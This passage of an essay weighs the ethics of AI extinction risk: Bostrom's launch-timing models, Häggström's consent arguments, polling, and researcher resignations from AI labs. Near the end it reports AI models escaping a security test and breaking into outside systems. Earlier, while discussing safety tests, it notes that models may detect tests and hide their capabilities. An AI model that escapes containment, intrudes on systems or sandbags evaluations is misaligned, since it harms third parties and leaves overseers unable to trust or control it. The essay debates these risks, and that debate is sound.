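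The advice to hurry is sound only to the extent that developers are likely to pause once the system is ready. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months, whereas some of the best pauses last for years. Racing to build the system would probably shrink the lead further, and the pressure to deploy will be greatest just when the system is ready, though Bostrom hopes that leaders will focus more on safety by then. The models also place the whole AI risk at the moment of launch, but a sufficiently dangerous system might escape or deceive its developers while they are still testing it.

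### What people alive now care about

People who count only the living can still value things other than years of life. Many parents care more about their children than about themselves, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly counts well-being and ignores such preferences. He imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects they would find the question crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

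Bostrom discusses concern for other people but thinks it roughly cancels out. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while they might want an earlier one to save her. That is a reasonable answer about families, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive, which has no counterpart favouring an earlier launch.

Even a modest wish to protect future generations greatly reduces the risk people would accept. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to launch after 9 years at a 19% risk, which gives a life expectancy of about 910 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

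In replies to critics, Bostrom has said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one part of a more complicated morality, worth studying separately, and points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Häggström anticipated a defence like this and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing the person-affecting analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

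Philosophers often work out the implications of a view they don't fully hold, and Bostrom states his restriction in the paper's subtitle and abstract. He also denies that the paper supports any particular policy. But in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only on one moral view, and such qualifications are easily lost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (*Import AI 445*, Clark, 2026).

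### A gamble on everyone, or the deaths of most

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose one option is a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, and the other is a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, so the formula ranks them equally, and slightly above leaving things as they are. Almost everyone would call the plan monstrous. But the plan leaves about 240 million survivors, so, as with Parfit's two wars, anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would consider the gamble even worse.

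Bostrom has answered that the simple formula was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop. He also argues that the plan would produce extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

These are fair reasons to think the plan is worse than the formula suggests, but they don't show that the gamble is any better. Bostrom's more detailed models still treat extinction as no more than the sum of individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that his model does too. He notes that many people don't regard a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the deaths of 10% of the population, and that their view could justify stricter limits.

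### Life extension without superintelligence

The surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Critics have suggested several alternatives: ordinary research on ageing, specialised AI that speeds up medicine without becoming superintelligent, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them).

Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people would still be alive to benefit. Even if ordinary medicine only halved the death rate, the 9-year wait in the earlier example would become 15 years, and people would launch at a 10% risk instead of 19%.

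But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety work in great detail. In his replies he points out that research on ageing has been slow and that very few people have signed up for cryonics. Specialised AI is harder to dismiss, because AI close to superintelligence could probably do a great deal for medicine. He expects clinical trials to delay the benefits, but trials would also delay many of the cures a superintelligence invented.

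The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. If the treatments reached only rich countries, or arrived decades after launch, people elsewhere would bear the full risk for a much smaller gain. Bostrom argues that poor, old and sick people have the least to lose and should generally want an earlier launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner. This seems right only if the worst off get the treatments.

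### *Astronomical Waste* and the case for waiting

More than 20 years earlier, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had taken an impersonal view and reached almost the opposite conclusion. It estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its 10 trillion stars could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling it.

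Bostrom argued that this is a reason to prioritise safety, although it looks like an overwhelming reason for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians who count future people should concentrate on reducing existential risk.

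In the last section of the 2003 paper, Bostrom had already noted that someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. The 2026 models calculate that trade-off in detail, so they don't show that he has abandoned the earlier argument.

A rough impersonal version of the timing model shows how far apart the two views are. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and the future would last a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of that future. Waiting therefore remains worthwhile for about 170 years, until the risk is around one in 100 million. This assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered plagues, carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and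 superintelligence would remove them, the best time to launch would be after about 38 years, at a risk of about 0.9%. That wait is four times as long as in the person-affecting calculation, and the risk at launch is about a twentieth as large.

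## Whether AI companies may impose the risk without consent

Jones and Bostrom wrote as if a single decision-maker were weighing the risk on everyone's behalf, but in practice a few companies decide, and they stand to profit. In the 2025 paper that compared AI with the Trinity test, Häggström argued that these companies are acting impermissibly, partly because they have asked almost nobody for consent.

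### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. You would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. The release would give millions of people a useful product, at some risk that the AI would seize control of the world and perhaps kill everyone. He notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of this risk, that it threatens eight billion people where the driver's threatens four people, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers for consent. He thinks all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

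The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the benefits are larger too. A passenger whose child needed a hospital might tell the driver to jump. So the analogy can't show that the risk of AI outweighs its benefits. It gives much stronger support to the claim that the driver has to ask the passengers, and that they may refuse even if he thinks the jump is worth it.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't show that the release was justified, since a decision with a 1% risk of catastrophe would still turn out safely 99 times out of 100.

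Häggström puts the current risk from AI development well into double-digit percentages, but his argument doesn't require readers to agree. He places the burden of proof on the developers, who should show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. He thinks their safety tests can't do this. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will encounter once the public has it. A clever model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they already know it isn't deceiving them. Even running the model to test it could be dangerous if it is very good at manipulating people.

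In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and added that more research was needed. Häggström sees a similarity to the ignition report. In both cases the people in charge went ahead without waiting for the further research.

Häggström asks developers only for a convincing case that the risk is small, much as regulators do with new medicines. If he asked them to prove that nothing could go wrong, Sunstein's objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle would apply, because such proof can be impossible. It seems fair to ask for a convincing case from the people who profit from the risk and know most about it. They can hardly reply that the danger is imaginary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of about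 10-25% in interviews while continuing to build AI.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Häggström doesn't say how small the risk would have to be to be acceptable. He would ignore a chance of 10^-30, because crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, although he is wary of expected values when probabilities are so small.

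In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. A 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

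Häggström treats the 2% as a general limit for AI development, but Aaronson meant it as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, such as the true theory of quantum gravity or an explanation of consciousness. He also assumed that humanity would get that knowledge. A slightly better chatbot offers much less, so even someone who shares Aaronson's Faust parameter has no reason to accept a 2% risk for each new model.

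Häggström's main warning is about this mistake. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Let p be the risk from one release. The chance of surviving it is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n independent releases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per release | Total after 10 releases | Total after 35 releases | Total after 100 releases | Releases before catastrophe is more likely than not |
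| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 30% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% | 35 |

To keep the total below 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The formula is too simple because it assumes that the risk of each release is independent of the others. The danger might depend mostly on a single unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can go disastrously wrong at all. In that case the first few safe releases would be reassuring, and 35 releases of similar models might be barely riskier than one. But companies keep releasing more capable models, so the safety of earlier models is only weak evidence that the next will be safe, and the risk per release could well be rising.

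*Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a reply to Aaronson, takes its title from a rule for sizing repeated bets. Under this rule, a gambler never stakes everything on an uncertain outcome, because anyone who keeps doing so eventually loses it all, even at favourable odds. A society can in effect bet a small part of what it has on most technologies, but not on one that poses an existential risk.

So any limit has to cover all the companies together, over the whole period in which they build dangerous systems, and no company can enforce such a limit by itself.

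### Could eight billion people consent?

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A reader told Häggström that he would accept a 1% risk for the potential gains from superintelligence, and would think seriously about 20%. Häggström answered that somebody should at least ask ordinary people's permission "before we set the world on fire". The reader is entitled to risk his own life, but he can't take this gamble without also taking it for everyone else.

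Bostrom's surgery analogy has a large gap. A surgeon may not operate until the patient understands the risks and agrees to them, but here the patient is the whole of humanity, and nobody has asked for its consent. It is hard to see how anyone could obtain it. If informed consent means that each person has a veto, one refusal among eight billion people would stop the project. By the same rule, one refusal could have stopped the railways or the electricity grid.

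The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Someone who votes against superintelligence and loses will bear the same risk as the people who voted for it. In 2008 Jukka Varelius examined whether a group could give informed consent collectively. In 2016 Pak-Hang Wong examined the problem of consent to geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest comparison with superhuman AI because it would also affect virtually everyone on Earth.

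Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't suit large engineering projects. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it. He thought neither condition was met in 2025.

This standard is more realistic but awkward to apply. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and Americans make up about 4% of the people at risk. Children can't vote anywhere, and they have the most years to lose. Still, a public decision protects voters in two ways that a company's private decision doesn't, because it can come with conditions and they can reverse it before the danger arrives.

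Aaronson had anticipated the complaint about consent. When people asked who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, he asked who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. This is a good reply to Häggström's view that AI companies would need democratic consent even if they only upended the job market, since few earlier industries would have passed that test. But the comparison doesn't justify imposing a risk of extinction, because society could adapt to cars after people saw what they did, and nobody had good reason to think a printing press might kill everyone.

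Aaronson also argued that refusing a technology harms people who never agreed to the refusal. In his example, activists in the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear plants so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuels. A halt to AI would also harm people without their consent if it delayed cures. A vote therefore seems better than a veto, which would let one cautious person decide for all the patients.

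### What Americans have told pollsters

Recent American polls suggest that the public, if asked for consent, would say "not yet". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports responses to a question about a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked when anyone should develop superhuman AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette about superintelligence, which the firm defined as AI that outdoes people at almost any task, from science to strategy and persuasion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

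| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, July-August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulation is stronger? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
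| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligence? | 58% opposed |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Most people don't want a permanent ban, however. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or no rules. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, though that question was about AI in general.

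Many people also worry about extinction without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This electorate falls short of the one Häggström wanted. Concern may have grown since. By the end of September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, although people can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely.

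These polls can't replace consent. They cover one country, and none of the questions is about whether people would accept a specific probability of death in exchange for a specific benefit. But a developer who claims that the public would agree if asked has to explain why most people in these polls say otherwise.

### Why driving is allowed

Someone who doesn't rely on consent can still argue that imposing a risk violates people's rights. The difficulty, which the philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974, is how small a chance of harm can be and still violate a person's rights. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive, because driving always carries some risk to others.

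The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why Nozick rejected the obvious solution of permitting any risk below a threshold. People who believe in rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates them. If there is no minimum size for a harm that is certain, it is hard to justify a minimum for one that is only possible.

Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. He considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. For example, I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we are both better off with cars. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risks and benefits, so a person who never drives might gain from ambulances and deliveries. The system may need to compensate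 people who start with disadvantages such as illness or disability.

Under Hansson's condition, drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, because the driver imposes far more risk on others than the exchange allows. The condition also explains why we don't leave road safety to each driver's judgement. Driving is acceptable as part of a system with licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and drivers don't set those rules themselves.

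A defender of AI development could argue that it belongs to a fair system of this kind, since everyone alive has gained from other people's inventions and each generation has borne some risk from new ones. But someone can accept innovation in general and reject the part of it that might kill everyone, just as people accept traffic without accepting street racing. The exchange is also unequal. A farmer in Malawi can't expose OpenAI to a comparable risk, owns no shares in it, and may wait years for any benefit.

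Independent checks on the risk, liability for smaller disasters and a credible plan for sharing the gains would all bring AI closer to Hansson's condition. It is unclear how close would be enough. Steigleder observed in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights hadn't got beyond "philosophical sketches", and Hansson's proposal doesn't set a numerical threshold.

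### Before the outcome, or after it

Hansson's condition also leaves open when to judge whether a system works to your advantage, since a system can be expected to benefit you and still kill you. Contractualists disagree on this point. Ex ante contractualists judge complaints by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists consider the complaints of the eventual victims.

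Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version of contractualism. Suppose a vaccine spares every child a week of painful illness but kills one in ten million. Each child's prospects improve, so none has a complaint in advance. On an ex post view, the child who dies has a far bigger complaint than any child who would otherwise have been ill for a week, and giving the vaccine looks wrong.

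*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) sets out a dilemma for contractualism. Ex post contractualism has trouble justifying the risks in most public policy. Ex ante contractualism can justify them, but it is unclear how it differs from adding up costs and benefits, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

Suikkanen adds in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante reasoning can lead to objectionable rules. A lottery that picked a few people each year for fatal medical experiments would improve everyone's prospects if the experiments saved enough lives, but hardly anyone would call it fair. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices.

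AI is an unusual case because everyone might share both the risk and the benefit. Suppose it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, and otherwise adds g years to every life. Someone who would otherwise live L more years has better prospects if

(1 − x) × (L + g) > L

which means that g has to be more than xL/(1 − x). The table gives the number of extra years at which each person breaks even. It includes 10% and 25% because those are roughly the chances that the heads of AI companies have mentioned.

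| Years left without AI | Extra years needed at 2% risk | Extra years needed at 10% risk | Extra years needed at 25% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| 70 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 23.3 |

An AI that carried a 2% risk of catastrophe but otherwise gave everyone two more years of life would improve every person's prospects. An ex ante contractualist, who judges a choice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, would find it hard to object if the only alternative were never to build it. At a 25% risk, a ten-year-old would need more than two extra decades of life for the gamble to improve their prospects.

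But contractualists compare principles, and one alternative is to build the AI later and more safely. A child would usually do better under that principle, but a dying person would do worse because the treatment would come too late. If AI could add centuries to a life, the dying person might have the largest complaint. So ex ante contractualism can support Bostrom's case for hurrying, provided the treatment reaches everyone, because anyone who would get nothing from it has a simple and strong reason to reject the gamble.

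The ex post version takes the standpoint of the people who die. In an extinction that means everyone, including the developers, so nobody could complain that others had profited from their death. They could still complain that they had lost their lives in a bet they never agreed to. If that complaint gets full weight however unlikely the catastrophe is, it rules out the bet unless somebody has an equally serious complaint against refusing it. People who would die of diseases that the technology could have cured might have such a complaint.

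Some contractualists might prefer to discount the complaint by the chance that there will be any victims, but this can make risking extinction strangely easy to justify. Suppose one scheme gives each person on Earth a separate 1% chance of dying, while a gamble has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The scheme is practically certain to kill about 80 million people, so the complaint against it is barely discounted. The gamble will probably kill nobody, so the complaint against it shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and the gamble becomes much easier to justify than the scheme. Ex ante contractualism ranks the two equally, since each person faces a 1% chance of dying either way. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that losing everybody is far worse than losing most people will think contractualism is missing something.

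Suikkanen proposes a combined version that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. On this view, the public has some complaint against AI companies even if the catastrophe never happens. This seems the most plausible of the three versions, because passengers whose taxi driver jumped the bridge without asking would be furious with him even if he landed safely.

### The charge against utilitarian staff

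*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, blames the danger partly on the moral views of people inside AI companies. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings, whatever their species. If AIs could turn the same resources into far more pleasure than humans can, the best outcome on this theory might give AIs nearly all resources. The essay concedes that staff with such views may not want humans to die out. The concern is that they would accept a risk of extinction to keep open a future full of blissful AIs. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge, these staff might still release AIs capable of taking over.

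The essay is right that total utilitarianism gives humans no special place. But the same theory is the basis of the strongest argument for patience, which Bostrom made in *Astronomical Waste*. A utilitarian who isn't sure that AIs feel anything has a further reason for caution, because a universe of unfeeling machines would be worth nothing. The most permissive figure in the debate, Bostrom's 97%, comes from counting only people alive now, whereas total utilitarians also count future people.

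There is little evidence about what the staff themselves believe. The essay's only numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who thinks that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because AI will be our moral superior, and one in twenty because it will be fitter to survive. These figures would be alarming if true, but they are one person's estimates. The essay also lists friendships and marriages between senior people at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement it describes as "utilitarian-aligned". These ties don't establish that the senior people are utilitarians themselves.

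The essay's quotations mostly come from people outside the companies. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, for instance, discussed a compromise in which AIs with a huge capacity for wellbeing get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. Tom Davidson, of the think tank Forethought, wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but as the essay acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not democracy. An anonymous survey asking the companies' employees whether they would trade human survival for a larger total of happiness would be much better evidence.

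Häggström explains the companies' behaviour without mentioning utilitarianism. He points to motives that would remain even if the companies employed no utilitarians: commercial incentives, overconfidence, the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway, and each company's belief that humanity is safer if that company gets there first.

The essay calls for the US government eventually to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies, and suggests that AIs follow Eigenism, a theory in which people care more about those they are closely connected to. But the public hasn't voted for Eigenism either, and screening employees for their moral beliefs would be hard to reconcile with an open society. A rule that no company may release a dangerous system without outside approval would restrain a utilitarian and an executive who only wanted to beat a competitor equally well.

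## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the choice to quit or stay

Nobody yet requires AI companies to get outside approval, so their employees have to decide for themselves whether to keep building systems they think might kill everyone. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

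### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon explained his resignation in seven posts on X, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that his criticisms of the two companies differed. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right, the problem at Anthropic is harder to fix, because taking the danger seriously might change how OpenAI's staff behave but has not stopped Anthropic's.

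Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Coxon's complaint: the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure the researchers are under. Coxon didn't accuse either company of faking that work. Mills (2026), in Axios' *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but expected that it might: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." So his warning was mostly a prediction, and he revealed no specific wrongdoing.

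Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he gave up less than a long-serving colleague would have, and he kept his shares in OpenAI. Those shares would probably lose value if governments slowed AI down as he wanted, which is another reason to think he is sincere, though sincerity doesn't make him right.

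Coxon had already suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary when Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he hadn't said what people were supposed to do. He was more specific at a Stanford event in November, which *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) describes. He wanted governments to agree that at most 5% of AI computing power would go to training, and to monitor chips to verify this. He thought pressure on governments would achieve more than protests against companies, and said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

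### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He also considered the risk from current models low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. His estimate of more than 10% is mainly about systems that nobody has built yet.

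Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) lists others who broadly agreed, including the Anthropic researcher Joe Benton. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

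By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over similar concerns had drawn. The blogger paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's story. That is plausible, but the post also came soon after several alarming incidents with AI agents and 18 minutes after *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon.

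Their agreement is good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, because, like the flu researchers, they are not independent of one another and could easily share a mistake. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that members of the public who hear "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's title assume it is an expert estimate, though nobody can test it. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, recalls causing a panic in a computer room as a student by announcing a fake virus. The comparison is a little unfair to Hubinger, because Cantrill knew there was no virus.

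But Hubinger's estimate still matters for judging his own choice. It implies at least 800 million expected deaths, so he needs a very good reason to work for a company that is helping to create the danger.

### The security experts

Some security experts thought Coxon was worried about the wrong thing. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel called the prediction of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026).

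One of the incidents that prompted Coxon to speak out happened in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits took a milder view. He told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He declined to predict the future, but thought better security practices might be a more attainable place to start than alignment. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that thousands of agents working together would eventually find a way through.

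Dinaburg and Coxon could both be right, since a model's escape from a badly isolated test today is weak evidence about whether anyone could contain a superintelligence. In July, Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models mainly to operational failures. After finding a fourth, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Better security would help under either explanation, and much of that work has to happen inside the companies.

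### Robinson's departure and Bengio's letter

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. One possible objection to Coxon, that he had worked on making models more capable and not on safety, does not apply to Robinson.

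On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, published an open letter in Transformer, a publication about AI. Bengio (2026) addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and told anyone who truly prioritised safety to leave the frontier companies. He said he had ignored warnings for years because he loved his work, until ChatGPT's release made that impossible. He didn't want to condemn people who stayed, and accepted that they had far more information and resources than outsiders, but he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough.

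Bengio also offered an alternative: LawZero, the non-profit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". His role there gives him an interest in persuading people to leave, though he was open about it, and the existence of such jobs strengthens his case.

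### Reasons to stay

The most common reason for staying is replaceability, the claim that somebody else would do the work anyway. AI companies apply the same argument to themselves, but Bengio points out that each American company believes it is the one that will deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be the most responsible, so the argument can't justify them all.

Employees also hope to have influence. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asks whether Coxon would have done more good by raising his concerns internally. An employee can object to a release before it happens, whereas an outsider usually hears about it afterwards. Coxon later gave this argument some support when he told the Stanford audience that the companies paid "lip service" to slowing down only because they feared a mass exodus of staff.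 If so, employees have some power because they might leave, and each of them loses it by leaving.

Some safety research also requires the newest models. Coxon told Mills that models now detect when researchers are testing them and reason about it, and the people best placed to study this are those with access before release. Investigating a break-in requires the company's records as well. Outsiders can study models that anyone can download, but the behaviour they most need to understand may appear first in the strongest systems. Laws could give independent researchers access to those systems, which would weaken this reason for staying.

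### How much difference a replacement makes

Replaceability depends on who the replacement is. Suppose an engineer's skill speeds up a dangerous project and so adds 10 in a million to the chance of extinction over a year. The engineer also reduces the risk by 4 in a million by catching mistakes and arguing for delays. The net effect is an extra 6 in a million, or 48,000 expected deaths.

If the engineer leaves, the risk changes by the replacement's net effect, minus the engineer's net effect of 6, minus any reduction in risk from the engineer's next job. The numbers in the table are invented and are all in chances per million. They include an assumed reduction of 3 for a job in outside safety research or policy.

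| Who takes over | Replacement's net effect | Change in risk if the engineer takes an unrelated job | Change in risk if the engineer takes an outside safety job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone equally skilled but careless | +10 | +4 | +1 |
| Someone slightly less skilled and careless | +8 | +2 | −1 |
| Someone equally skilled and equally careful | +6 | 0 | −3 |
| Someone much less skilled and careless | +5 | −1 | −4 |
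| Nobody | 0 | −6 | −9 |

Staying is clearly better only in the first row, where the replacement is just as good at the job and much less careful. If the replacement is identical, leaving does no harm, and the choice depends on the leaver's next job. The replacement's previous employer also matters, because hiring someone from a bank adds to the total effort on AI, while hiring from a rival slows the rival down.

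A safety researcher who would be replaced has a reason to quit. If the researcher reduces the risk by 4 in a million and a replacement would reduce it by 3 in a million, staying adds a reduction of only 1 in a million. An outside job that reduced the risk by 2 in a million would be better. But if the company wouldn't fill the post, staying would reduce the risk by the full 4 in a million.

The calculation is also easy to bias, because the person estimating how much risk the engineer's caution removes is usually the one who wants to keep the job. If that caution removes only 1 in a million instead of 4, the engineer's net effect is 9 in a million, and in the second row leaving for an unrelated job lowers the risk by 1 instead of raising it by 2.

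### George and the weapons laboratory

Suppose staying would lead to better outcomes than quitting. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams asked whether that would settle the matter, using the example of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, and his family is suffering. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will go on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

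George's case fits the first row of the table, with his family as a further reason to accept. For a utilitarian, he should obviously take the job. Williams thought he should refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, different from their responsibility for what they fail to prevent others from doing. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments that make him who he is, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans changed the calculation.

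An obvious objection is that George's integrity won't matter to the victims of the weapons. In the table's first row, leaving for an unrelated job adds 32,000 expected deaths, and someone who accepts that to preserve their own integrity looks self-indulgent. Williams didn't think integrity should always take priority. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting one himself, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it. So replaceability matters but isn't decisive by itself.

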